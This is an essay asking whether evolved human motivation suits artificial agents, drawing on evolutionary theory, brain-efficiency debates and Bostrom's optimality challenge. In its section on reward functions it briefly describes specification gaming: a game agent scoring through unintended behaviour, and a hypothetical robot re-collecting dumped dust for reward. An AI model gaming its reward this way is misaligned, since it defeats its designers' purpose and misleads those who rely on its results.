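# Is Evolved Human Motivation a Good Template for Artificial Agents?

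## The question and the two opposing arguments

Human motivation is the system of drives, feelings and emotions that leads people to pursue some things, avoid others, and try harder at some times than at others. Its foundations evolved in animals that had to eat, escape predators and raise young. An artificial agent, a program or robot that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, has no such history, so its designer has to decide what it will pursue and how hard. One proposal is to copy human motivation. The opposing view is that human motivation suits the problems of ancestral animals, and that an engineer with different materials and purposes should start somewhere else.

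### Natural selection, fitness and adaptation

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* takes this list from the biologist Richard Lewontin and illustrates the process with an example of Darwin's. Wolves differ in leg length. Longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs. The cubs inherit the long legs, so the next generation contains more long-legged wolves than the last. Many rounds of this process, acting without foresight on one small variation after another, can turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye.

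*Fitness* is an organism's expected contribution of gene copies to later generations. Small differences in fitness add up over generations. Suppose a new variant makes up 1 percent of the copies of some gene. Animals with one copy of the variant leave 5 percent more offspring than animals with none, and animals with two copies leave 10 percent more. Weighting each type of animal by its fitness and dividing by the population's average gives the variant's share in the next generation. Repeating this calculation puts the variant's share above half after about 95 generations.

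An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in ancestral conditions, though it may no longer do so. Many adaptations stand in for selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. Bitter berries were often poisonous, so animals that disliked the taste spat out the berries before the poison could kill them. The taste is a *proxy*, something pursued or avoided in place of the real objective because the two usually occurred together. Proxies fail when the two don't occur together, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet.

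### Drive, affect, emotion and motivation

A hiker who has missed lunch is picking blackberries when something large crashes through the bushes behind her. Her hunger is a *drive*, a built-in push towards a kind of outcome, in this case eating. The crash sets off fear. Fear is an *emotion*, a temporary and coordinated change in attention, readiness and evaluation. She looks at the bushes instead of the berries, her muscles tense, and a gap in the hedge that was irrelevant to her a second ago now looks like a way out.

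*Affect* is the wider term, for any state with a good or bad side that steers behaviour. It includes the discomfort of hunger, the pleasure of a ripe berry, the fear, and any low mood she may have had since breakfast. *Motivation* is whatever selects her goals and sets how hard she pursues them. Her goal was to gather food, and within a second it changes to getting away. When a deer walks out of the bushes, her fear fades in a minute or so, and she starts picking again because she is still hungry.

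These definitions leave open whether the states feel like anything, so we can apply them to machines without first settling whether machines are conscious. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly say that artificial emotion does not imply human-like feeling. They define it as the technical integration of emotional states into a system's internal representations and decisions. A call-centre program that labels a caller as angry only recognises emotion. To have artificial emotion in their sense, it would need an internal state that changed how the program allocated attention or ranked its goals.

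### Reward functions and what an agent ends up wanting

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from scores. The *reward function* is the rule that scores what happens to the agent. It does not always describe what the agent wants, though it is natural to read it that way.

*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the point with a robot that puts away trash. A trainer presses a button each time trash goes into the can, and each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. After enough presses, the robot works to get trash put away. Even if it learns that the button strengthens these computations, it need not try to seize the button, because its training strengthened computations about trash and never ones about the button. The essay limits this claim to methods that adjust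 behaviour directly, without planning over a model of the world, and grants that some people do come to care about reward for its own sake. A planning agent is a harder case, since it can predict which actions bring reward and choose them for that reason.

The reward function can also differ from what the designer wanted. OpenAI trained a game-playing agent using the score as an easily measured proxy for what its designers wanted, and the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players through behaviour they had not intended. One common source of such errors, according to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, is that people write their beliefs about good means into a reward function that should express only their ends. For example, someone who wants a clean floor might reward a robot for the dust it collects, and the robot could then earn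 reward by tipping the dust out and collecting it again.

Natural selection shows the same kind of gap. It favoured genes that got copied, but it produced people who want food, sex, company and the good opinion of their neighbours, and hardly anyone wants to copy their genes as an end in itself.

Current language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their dispositions in two main stages. In the first, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of human-written text. *Gradient descent*, a form of training that adjusts all of a network's parameters in the direction that most reduces its error, makes the model more likely to predict the actual word the next time. The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the version that uses human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.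 Developers also reward models for solving problems with checkable solutions. Neither stage scores a model on survival or offspring, and Heylighen concludes that language models have "acquired preferences" where organisms have inherent values. But the text in the first stage comes from people with evolved motives, so models can learn human patterns without anyone having decided to copy them.

### Three senses of "template"

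A *template* is a model to copy. A designer who uses human motivation as a template could copy what humans want, the mechanisms that produce those wants, or the behavior that results.

Work on the mammalian roots of human values mostly concerns wants. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest describing human values using affective neuroscience, the study of the brain systems behind emotion, so that designers can give autonomous agents compatible goals. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) offers a possible breakdown of these values, starting with the reward systems that all mammals share (play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care) and adding human elaborations such as storytelling and gift giving.

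Using human motivation as a template can mean two things. An agent that copied a person's wants literally would want its own dinner and standing among its peers, while an agent with goals compatible with human values would want people to have these things. The second agent uses human wants as information about what to bring about, and need not share any of them.

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) sort proposals by which level of the brain they would copy: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, or the physical implementation in cells and synapses. Inferring the brain's own reward functions works at the level of the problem, and simulating a whole brain in detail works at the level of implementation. *Brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical AI with human-level generality that learns by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain, would copy the algorithm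 but could still have a reward function quite unlike a human's.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early case against human-shaped thinking about AI, Yudkowsky (2001) uses "Friendly" to describe conduct, meaning outward behaviour that people would call friendly, whatever produces it. Copying conduct alone can take little effort, but it sometimes has drawbacks. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot helped people with an assembly task. Users found the version that apologised and showed emotion more personable than a neutral one, but it took significantly longer to finish the job.

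A designer can copy the want, the machinery or the conduct without copying the other two. Human fear, for example, serves the want to stay alive and unhurt. Its machinery includes fast, coarse detection of danger and the power to interrupt whatever else is going on, and the conduct it produces includes freezing and bolting. The designer of a robot that carries medicines around a hospital may well find this machinery useful, because a patient stepping into the robot's path ought to interrupt its delivery routine before any careful planning has finished. She has no use for the want, since the hospital can replace the robot, or for the bolting, since an eighty-kilogram robot could hurt someone. So she copies the interrupt and has it apply the brakes when people are in danger. Someone designing a telephone helpline might copy only the conduct, giving the system a patient and sympathetic manner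 but no fear-like interrupt.

### The argument for copying

The case for using human motivation as a template has four premises:

1. Humans are the only known generally capable agents.
2. Some humans are reliably kind.
3. Human motivation explains much of both the capability and the kindness.
4. Designs that have come through long testing are hard to improve on.

If all of these hold, anyone who wants a capable and kind agent should start with human motivation and have a specific reason for each departure from it.

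Mineault and colleagues come close to stating the first three premises. They call humans the only known agents capable of general intelligence, credit them with the ability to explore safely and to cooperate, and attribute these properties to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. Anyone who considers language models generally intelligent would have to weaken the first premise, but those models learned from human text, so they are hardly an independent second case.

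The second premise is qualified with "some" because Mineault and colleagues warn that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce warfare, prejudice and favouritism towards one's own group along with the brain's strengths. Copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would not, in their view, solve the problem, because a copy that has different experiences may turn out differently, as genetically identical twins do. They recommend copying selectively and keeping features such as cooperation and the ability to understand other minds.

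The third premise goes further than they do. A brain's architecture and learning algorithms include much besides motivation, such as perception and memory, and someone could think human capability comes mainly from those. A defender of copying has to hold that the drives and emotions also contribute substantially to it.

The fullest statement of the fourth premise comes from a debate about medicine. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg set out a rule of thumb for judging proposals to enhance human beings, which Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) revised in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. They start from the view that interventions in complex evolved systems often fail or backfire. Even repairing such systems is hard, and they mention a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900. They therefore ask anyone who proposes an enhancement why, if the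 change would be beneficial, humans have not already evolved that way. The same challenge extends to anyone who designs an agent without fear or without attachment to others. If agents do better without these, the designer should explain why humans have them.

### The argument against copying

The opposing case has three premises:

1. Evolution worked under limits that engineers do not share.
2. Evolution could reach only some designs.
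3. Evolution selected for reproduction, and not for what people want from an artificial agent.

On this view, the presence of a motive in humans is weak evidence that an engineered agent should have it.

The premises closely match the three kinds of answer that Bostrom and colleagues accept to their own challenge. They call the first kind *altered tradeoffs*. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, or about 60 percent in newborns. In ancestral conditions, where food was often scarce, a brain that used more energy could do more harm than good. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a newborn's head. Modern food supplies and caesarean sections have loosened both limits for humans, and neither limit applies to a machine. Any feature of human motivation that exists to save energy, or to cope with a brain of limited size, may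 therefore solve a problem the machine doesn't have.

The second kind of answer is *evolutionary incapacity*. An engineer can start with a goal and work backwards to the steps that achieve it, using tools and materials that no organism could have evolved. Natural selection can't do this, so some good designs may never have arisen. Bostrom and colleagues advise caution with this answer, because evolution has often used primitive means to do things that engineers still can't do with advanced ones.

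They call the third kind *value discordance* and illustrate it with a mediocre technician who could never design a good car but can turn a BMW into a crude rain collector. If he wants to collect rain, he has improved the car, and he could do so without special talent because his purpose differs from the manufacturer's. Similarly, human drives may be superb at getting genes into the next generation but poorly suited to an assistant. Heylighen adds that competition for resources gave social animals a drive for dominance, and he traces wars and coups to that drive.

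Both sides can draw on the same work, because Bostrom and colleagues treat the challenge as a default and the three answers as exceptions to establish case by case. The argument against copying has these exceptions as general premises. The main dispute is how often the exceptions apply to drives and emotions, and the answer could easily be different for hunger than for sympathy.

The three premises are not equally strong objections to every kind of copying. Value discordance is strongest as an objection to copying human wants, while the limits on evolution's materials and reach apply mostly to copying the machinery. None of the three is a strong objection to copying conduct, since a designer can judge conduct directly by whether people are better off for it. A defender of copying can reply that conduct without the motives behind it may hold up only in situations that resemble the ones the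 designer copied it from.

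## Efficient for an organism and efficient for any machine

A design can be efficient for an organism and still be outperformed by a machine. A cheetah is extremely fast for an animal, but an ordinary car can overtake it. Anyone who wants to copy human motivation because evolution tested it for so long is assuming that it does its job well, so other designs will probably do it worse. Whether that follows depends on whether those other designs include machines or only organisms.

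### Two kinds of efficiency

To compare designs we need a performance measure, some number that goes up as a design does its job better. Running speed is one. Next, picture three collections of designs. The smallest holds those that a lineage can reach from its ancestors through inherited changes, each of which has to survive in a living animal. A larger collection holds everything that living cells could build if someone supplied the right genes. The largest holds everything that physics allows. Each collection contains the smaller ones, so the best scores line up:

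best for the lineage ≤ best for cells ≤ best for physics

*Constrained efficiency* means being as good as possible given the materials, history and resources an organism has. We measure it by dividing the organism's score by the best score its lineage could reach. *Absolute efficiency* means being as good as physics allows, whatever the materials or history, so we divide the same score by the best score physically possible.

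Suppose an animal scores 19 on some measure. The best score its lineage could have reached is 20, the best that anything built by cells could reach is 40, and the physical limit is 4,000. The animal's constrained efficiency is 19/20, or 95 percent, and its absolute efficiency is 19/4,000, or 0.475 percent. The *history gap*, from 20 to 40, exists because the lineage started from particular ancestors and changed in small steps. The *materials gap*, from 40 to 4,000, exists because the animal is made of cells. Absolute efficiency is constrained efficiency multiplied by the ratios for the two gaps: 0.95 × 20/40 × 40/4,000 = 0.00475. For real traits, biologists can measure the animal and can often calculate the physical limit, but the two scores in between are mostly guesswork because nobody knows the full range of what cells could build.

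There is also a *purpose gap*, separate from efficiency, because selection favored designs that increased fitness, while an engineer has her own purpose. An animal could be 100 percent efficient at promoting its own fitness, on every count above, and still do nothing she wants. Bostrom and colleagues give contraception as an example. People never evolved a way to switch off their fertility at will, but this doesn't show that such a switch is hard to make, since it would probably have lowered fitness.

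### Wide gaps and narrow gaps

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at up to 100 metres a second, according to Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on how near the brain comes to physical limits. The essay puts the speed of a signal in a wire at roughly half the speed of light, which is about 1.5 million times faster, and optical fibre is a little faster still. When a tall woman stubs her toe, her fastest fibres take about 20 milliseconds to carry a signal two metres to her brain. In the same time, a signal in a wire could travel 3,000 kilometres.

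Most of this gap comes from the materials organisms can make. A wire needs continuous metal. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals but, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, cannot join them into a wire. An animal has to send its signals by letting charged atoms through the membrane of a nerve fibre, which triggers the next stretch of membrane, and so on along the fibre.

Comparing animals also suggests a history gap. Squid have a giant nerve fibre for emergency escapes, up to about a millimetre thick, that carries signals at around 25 metres a second. A human fibre one-fiftieth as thick can be four times as fast, because other cells wrap it in fatty insulation. So cells can make this insulation, but the squid's ancestors never evolved it.

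A trait can also be near one limit and far from another. According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, human nerve fibres may already be at or close to their minimum physically possible size.

Plants also capture energy much less efficiently than machines can. A typical crop stores about 1 percent or less of the sunlight that falls on its field in a year, while an ordinary solar panel turns around 20 percent of the light that reaches it into electricity. These figures overstate the panel's advantage, because the plant's energy is stored as fuel while the panel's current has to be used at once. Using the current to split water and storing the hydrogen would lose perhaps a third to a half of the energy, but the panel would still be about ten times as efficient. A wheat plant also builds itself from air, water and a few minerals, so the panel's lead would shrink if the measure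 included manufacturing.

Other parts of organisms have almost no room for improvement. A rod, a retinal cell that works in dim light, gives a measurable electrical response to a single photon. That is the smallest amount of light there is, so no machine can detect less. Machines can catch a larger share of the photons, because many that enter the eye miss the light-sensitive pigment, while the best superconducting detectors register more than nine in ten. But those detectors work only within a few degrees of absolute zero, and a rod works at body temperature.

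The enzyme ATP synthase comes similarly close to its limit. Cells store energy by pumping protons to one side of a membrane. As the protons flow back through the enzyme, they turn a rotor that drives the reaction that makes ATP, the fuel for most of the cell's work. When the enzyme runs slowly, nearly all the energy the protons release is stored in the ATP. Making proteins is also very efficient, according to the physicist David Wolpert in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). Both processes have advantages that fear of embarrassment lacks: they are ancient, every cell depends on the proteins and ATP they make, and their machinery works at the scale of single molecules.

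### Whether the brain is near physical limits

Cannell thinks the gap is narrow for the brain. He argues that it is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts of power, the brain's cooling limits and a lifetime's experience. He estimates that its energy efficiency is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for something its size. He says that if brains are extremely efficient, machines with human-level abilities will have to become brain-like, and people will have to train and raise them vaguely like humans.

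His argument starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat a computer gives off when it erases one bit of information. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 0.018 electronvolts, roughly a hundredth of the energy of a photon of visible light.

Cannell then adds the energy needed for wiring and calculation. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use a minimum amount of energy to pass on a bit. He treats each signal that crosses a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, as a multiplication of the signal by a stored strength. A synapse does this with many charged particles, and random variation among them makes the result less precise. He estimates that a synapse needs about 100,000 particles to be as precise as an eight-bit number, which distinguishes 256 levels. By his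 estimates, wiring and synapses each need 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain, not very far below the 10 watts it uses.

He thinks the brain's slowness has a similar explanation. A brain that ran a million times faster would use about 10 megawatts and get hotter than the surface of the sun. The power estimate is harder to dismiss than the temperature estimate, which is doubtful because it assumes the brain loses heat only by radiation, when in fact blood carries the heat away.

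*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, accepts the Landauer limit but rejects most of what he adds to it. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally means erasing at most 16 bits, which requires less than 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell's method, which uses many particles, requires about 6,000, nearly 19,000 times as much. Moving a bit need not use any energy, because a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which dissipate the energy they use to represent a bit, and that machines able to recover it may never be practical. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

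Some critics think Cannell's figures don't hold for conventional hardware either. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* gives the results of a contest for technical arguments about his essay. In one winning entry, a contestant calculated the heat loss in a 100-metre coaxial cable. A 1-watt signal loses 906 milliwatts along the cable, which can carry about 160 billion bits a second. This comes to about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules Cannell gives as a lower bound. Wires in computer chips do use 10 to 100 femtojoules, but the contestant attributed that to engineering constraints.

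Steven Byrnes, another winner, objected to the tile model itself because the voltage in a short wire rises along the whole length at once, so no tile has to copy a bit from its neighbour. The contest's organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and judged the tile model probably invalid, but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

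Yudkowsky had put the brain's energy use at half a million times the limit. In remarks quoted by the contestant spxtr, he says that one signal across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and thousands of charged atoms, all of which the cells must then pump back. He doubts that such a system could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Wolpert also expects nerve signalling to be very far from the limit. So does the physicist Jess Riedel in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), partly because a nerve has so many moving parts that it needs redundancy.

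Much of this disagreement is about which designs to compare the brain with. Cannell compares it with the kinds of machine that engineers know how to build, while his critics compare it with everything physics allows. The critics have the better case about absolute efficiency, because it is defined by what physics allows. Cannell's account of why a 10-watt organ should be slow and have an enormous memory is more persuasive, but it supports a claim about constrained efficiency rather than absolute efficiency.

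The brain uses orders of magnitude less energy for learning than modern AI systems do, according to Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*. This suggests that machines have room to improve, though it doesn't show where the limit is. Engineers may not care much about energy anyway. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains with birds, which fly very efficiently per calorie. If jet fuel is cheap and the passenger wants to get from New York to London quickly, a less efficient aeroplane is better. Another commenter asked how much of the computation Cannell attributes to the brain is necessary for thinking at all. A brain could be the most energy-efficient way to do everything a brain does, and thinking might need only a small part of that.

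### What biologists mean by an optimal trait

When biologists call a trait optimal, they usually mean something like constrained efficiency. Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended this use in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990). The modeller lists the options open to the animal, chooses a quantity that should rise and fall with fitness, such as food per hour, and works out which option maximises it. She then compares that prediction with what the animal does.

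Parker's work on dung flies is a well-known example. Males wait for females around fresh cowpats. The longer a male mates with one female, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before, and he could spend that time looking for another female. He does best if he leaves when his gain per minute falls to his average over the cycle of searching and mating. Based on actual fertilisation rates and search times, he should leave after about 41 minutes, and real males left after about 36.

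A match this close suggests that the modeller has understood what the males are trading off, but the five-minute discrepancy suggests that she has left something out. Parker and Maynard Smith conceded that such models do not demonstrate that selection produces optimal designs. Modellers assume optimality to test ideas about the constraints. Because the options are limited to what a fly could plausibly do, the model does not show whether a differently built insect could fertilise eggs faster.

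Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had attacked looser versions of this reasoning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They complained that biologists divided animals into separate traits, made up a purpose for each, and made up another when the first failed. Spandrels are the tapering spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. The mosaics in St Mark's in Venice fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them. They argued that some traits are by-products, as spandrels are, and that others spread by chance. They agreed with Darwin that selection is the main cause of evolutionary change but not the only one.

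Their objection applies to motives. Grief might serve a function, or it might only be a by-product of attachment that people feel when someone dies. If it is a by-product, a designer who copied grief because she assumed it was selected for would be copying a spandrel. Her agent might still grieve without her intending it, if attachment leads to grief in any kind of mind.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

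Bostrom and Sandberg offered their challenge as a practical test that does not depend on evolution being optimal. We can now compare the gaps with its three acceptable answers: altered tradeoffs, evolutionary incapacity and value discordance.

Evolutionary incapacity covers several situations, so the answers do not match the gaps one for one. All the examples here come from the 2021 revision of the challenge.

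| Why humans lack the trait | Example | Where the shortfall lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cells could not make it | A titanium skeleton | Materials gap |
| Small steps towards it made things worse | Having no appendix | History gap |
| There was too little time | Digesting milk, for the 65 percent of adults who can't | Between the organism and the best its lineage could reach |
| It would not have raised fitness | Fertility that people can switch off at will | Purpose gap |
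| It would not have paid in ancestral conditions | A weaker craving for rich food | None of the gaps, since the conditions changed |

The table includes the appendix because a smaller one gets infected more easily. An ancestor with no appendix might have done better, but ancestors with a partly shrunken one did worse.

Altered tradeoffs fall outside the gaps because they concern the conditions under which a design is judged. Ancestral hunter-gatherers benefited from watching for predators and enemies, and they never had to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. A person who looks up at every noise may therefore be well suited to the savannah but not to an office. For a machine, nearly all the conditions are different, including what it runs on, what can damage it and whether its owner has a replacement.

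Bostrom and Sandberg wrote the challenge for people who want to alter humans. It is persuasive largely because humans already function, so a change may break something. When researchers engineered mice to have better memories, for example, the mice also became more sensitive to pain. A designer who starts from nothing has no working system to disturb. Building an agent without fear is different from removing fear from a person, whose attention, memory and judgement all developed with fear in place.

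When nobody understands why humans have some trait, Bostrom and colleagues advise great caution about changing it. The default of leaving a trait alone also doesn't apply to a new agent, which has no existing traits. Including fear therefore needs a reason just as much as omitting it does. This weakens the argument for copying, which requires a reason only for departing from the human design.

Bostrom and colleagues' answer to an earlier criticism also fails for the design of new agents. The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the challenge assumes evolution is better at optimising than it is. Bostrom and colleagues replied that overestimating evolution would only cause false alarms, and that any enhancement that still passed would be all the safer. This reply works when the cautious choice is to do nothing. But when someone is deciding what to put into a new agent,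 overestimating evolution leads them to copy useless or harmful features.

The challenge is still useful for finding out what a trait does. Take sleep, one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples. If people slept only to save energy, those who took a drug to stay awake would need little more than some extra food. But sleep has other functions, which scientists do not understand well. An engineer can meet her machine's energy needs by plugging it into the wall, but the machine may still need something to perform those other functions. Bostrom and colleagues compare their rule to G. K. Chesterton's advice that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out why it is there before taking it down. An engineer designing a machine from scratch has no existing trait to remove, but she should still check whether her machine faces the problems that the trait solves.

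Value discordance still applies fully to machines, and probably matters more for them than for people. People want to be healthy and to see well, and both help them survive, so human purposes overlap with fitness. A hospital has no comparable reason to want its delivery robot to look after itself first.

### What "efficient" can mean for a motive

Physics limits how fast a signal can travel, but nobody has worked out a comparable limit for a motive such as jealousy, so anyone who calls a motive efficient has to say what it is efficient at. They could mean that it requires little computation, as when a mouse bolts from any shadow. More often they mean that the behaviour it produces raised the fitness of the animal's ancestors about as much as was possible for them. A motive can be efficient in either sense without producing what a designer wants.

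Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary drug that makes people more compassionate. Selection could easily have produced a natural substance with the same effect, so the lack of one suggests that more compassion would have lowered fitness. Very compassionate people might have failed to make credible threats, spared enemies who later came back, or helped others who could never repay them. To everyone else, these may be good reasons to want more compassion. The level of compassion that was best for human fitness could therefore still be too low for an artificial nurse.

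The same example shows that a designer can't always justify departing from human motives by saying that evolution was unable to produce something better. No animal could have evolved a silicon chip. But if more compassion or less anger takes only a different dose of some substance in the brain, neither missing materials nor bad starting points explain why humans don't have it. A designer who wants an agent with a different balance of motives will usually have to argue that conditions have changed or that her purpose differs from reproduction, both of which are often true.

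How efficient a motive is can also depend on what everyone else is doing. Bostrom and colleagues mention a suggestion that sociopathy persisted among humans because exploiting others benefits the exploiter when few people do it, but not when many do. A company that released a million copies of the same agent therefore could not assume that a strategy that worked for a few humans would work for every copy.

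Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, that would not show what an agent should want. Cannell's measures exclude how well the brain's learned algorithms suit their tasks. A commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* observed that engineers can change an AI's reward function without making new chips. The same efficient hardware could therefore run an agent with human motivations or one with quite different motivations.

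So a motive with high constrained efficiency may be a poor choice for a machine, since any of the three gaps could separate what served the animal from what would serve the designer. But it may also be an excellent choice, because the best design in a small set is sometimes the best in a much larger one. A rod cell's response to a single photon, for example, is about as good as detection can get. In behaviour, the reasoning behind the dung fly's rule for when to leave doesn't depend on cells or offspring, so the designer of an apple-picking robot could use the rule too, though not the fly's figure of 36 minutes. The robot would move to the next tree when its picking rate fell to its average for the whole orchard, including driving time.

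## Why random mutation reaches only some designs

The history gap is the difference between what cells could build and what a lineage can reach. It exists because natural selection works one small change at a time.

### One change at a time

Suppose a newborn rabbit has a new mutation, a copying error in its DNA. Most mutations make little difference, many do harm and a few help. The rabbit has to grow up, find food and escape foxes with this one. If it has no offspring, the mutation disappears. If it breeds, each of its young has an even chance of inheriting the mutation, and those that do face the same test. A helpful mutation may spread in this way until every rabbit has it, and later mutations then arise in rabbits that already carry it.

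As rabbits evolve, every intermediate form has to be able to survive and reproduce. A car maker can close a factory for six months to switch from petrol engines to electric ones, but a lineage that fails to reproduce for one generation is extinct. John Maynard Smith compared evolution to a word game in which a player turns WORD into GENE by changing one letter at a time, and every step has to be a word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE.

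The comparison is imperfect because the player can choose GORE knowing that it leads to GONE, while selection has no foresight. A mutation spreads because it helps its carriers now, or occasionally by luck. What it might make possible a million years later doesn't affect how many offspring they leave. Feathers, for example, must have been useful for something else, probably warmth or display, before they were useful for flight.

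### How often a helpful mutation spreads, and how fast

Suppose carriers of a new mutation leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everyone else. If they leave 3 percent more, *s* is 0.03.

Even a helpful mutation usually disappears, because it starts in one individual and individuals have bad luck. In a stable population, a typical non-carrier leaves one copy of its genes in the next generation and our carrier leaves 1.03. If the actual number varies at random around that average, the chance of leaving none at all is e^−1.03, or about 36 percent. Now let *p* be the chance that the mutation escapes loss for good. It dies out only if the line of every offspring dies out, so 1 − *p* = e^−(1 + *s*)*p*. When *s* is small, the solution is close to

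*p* ≈ 2*s*

For our mutation this is 6 percent (the exact solution is 5.8). J. B. S. Haldane published the result in 1927. Population size does not appear in the result because nearly all the risk of losing the mutation comes early, when it has few carriers. Once there are a hundred carriers, that risk is well under 1 percent.

The time to spread does depend on population size, though only weakly. Each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + *s*. In a population of *N* individuals, the ratio starts near 1/*N*, with a single carrier, and ends near *N*, with a single non-carrier. It therefore has to grow by a factor of *N*², which takes roughly

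*t* ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations

With *s* = 0.03 and *N* = 100,000, this comes to 768 generations, as Yudkowsky calculates in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). A population five times as large takes only 107 more generations. A 1 percent advantage in a population of a million takes 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years for humans at 25 years per generation.

The mutation also has to occur. In a population of a million, with one error per hundred million DNA letters per generation, a particular change to a particular letter turns up about once in a hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of spreading, one that spreads will take nearly 1,700 generations to appear, on average.

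Both formulas assume a small, steady advantage, a well-mixed population of constant size, no competing helpful mutations, and an *N* × *s* well above 1. The first also assumes that chance causes only ordinary variation in how many young each animal has. Where a few males father most of the young, as in elephant seals, chance matters more and a helpful mutation is more likely to disappear. A mutation that helps only animals with two copies also spreads much less readily, because at first hardly any animal has two.

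### Parts that depend on each other

Yudkowsky then considers an adaptation with two parts. Mutation A is useful by itself. Mutation B gives a 5 percent advantage to animals that have A and does nothing for the rest. If 1 percent of the population has A, then B helps only one in a hundred of the animals that carry it, so its average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent. Once every animal has A, that chance is 10 percent. B therefore has little chance of spreading until A is common, and a third part that needs both has little chance until B is common too. Each of these delays may last a thousand generations or more.

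This is somewhat too pessimistic. Once half the population has A, B's average advantage is already 2.5 percent and its chance of spreading is 5 percent, so B can start to spread before A has finished. In sexual species, mutations that don't depend on each other can also spread at the same time, because mating brings them together in the same offspring. Long delays therefore build up only for parts that need each other.

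Yudkowsky points out that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. She can write the ninth part before the eighth exists because she knows what the eighth will do. One commenter replied that blind trial and error can still be worthwhile if each trial takes few enough resources. Bacteria do run an enormous number of such trials. But B is useful only once A is common, and if A does nothing by itself, it can become common only by luck.

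### Fitness valleys

The better design is even harder to reach if A is harmful by itself. Suppose an animal's present design has a fitness of 1, a design with both A and B has 1.1, and a design with only one of them has 0.95. Biologists picture such cases as a landscape in which height stands for fitness. The population is on one hill, and every short route to a higher hill nearby crosses a *fitness valley*. Even in a population of a thousand, the chance that a mutation with a 5 percent disadvantage spreads to everyone by luck is less than one in a trillion trillion.

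Very large populations can sometimes cross a fitness valley without the whole population first becoming less fit. A few carriers of a harmful mutation, A, may survive for some generations, and if a second mutation, B, that makes the combination beneficial occurs in one of them before they die out, the two can spread together. This works best in bacteria and when the crossing needs only two mutations. It is much less likely to work when the crossing needs ten.

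Wheels may be one design that random mutation rarely reaches. Yudkowsky counts only three times that a freely rotating wheel evolved, and the two he could name are both molecular: the rotor in ATP synthase and the one that turns a bacterium's tail. It is hard to imagine a series of useful steps from a leg to a wheel on an axle, since a wheel that is still partly attached doesn't turn. But wheels are also of little use without roads. Deer could lack wheels because the intermediate forms would be less fit or because wheeled deer would get stuck, and we can't tell which by observing deer.

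One common reason for valleys is that most genes have several effects. For example, the mice engineered for better memory were also more sensitive to pain. A mutation that improves one organ may damage another, and selection acts on the combined effect. A later mutation might remove the damage, but the first one has to persist in the population until then.

### When improvements are too small

Luck also limits how finely selection can tune a design. In a population of *N* individuals, a mutation that makes no difference still has a 1/*N* chance of spreading, because one individual's copy of the gene will eventually be the ancestor of all later copies. Motoo Kimura's formula extends Haldane's to cover harmful and neutral mutations: the chance of spreading is (1 − e^−2*s*) / (1 − e^−2*Ns*). For a population of 10,000, it gives these figures.

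| Effect on number of offspring | Chance of spreading to everyone |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 percent more | 1 in 500 |
| 0.001 percent more | 1 in 9,100 |
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 percent fewer | 1 in 11,100 |

A mutation with an advantage of one part in a thousand is much more likely to spread than one with a disadvantage of the same size, but at one part in a hundred thousand their chances are barely distinguishable. The change happens at around 1/*N*, where *N* is the population size. Biologists call this limit the *drift barrier*, after drift, which is change in a population through chance alone. A trait can improve until the remaining improvements are worth less than about 1/*N*. After that, small gains and small losses accumulate almost equally often.

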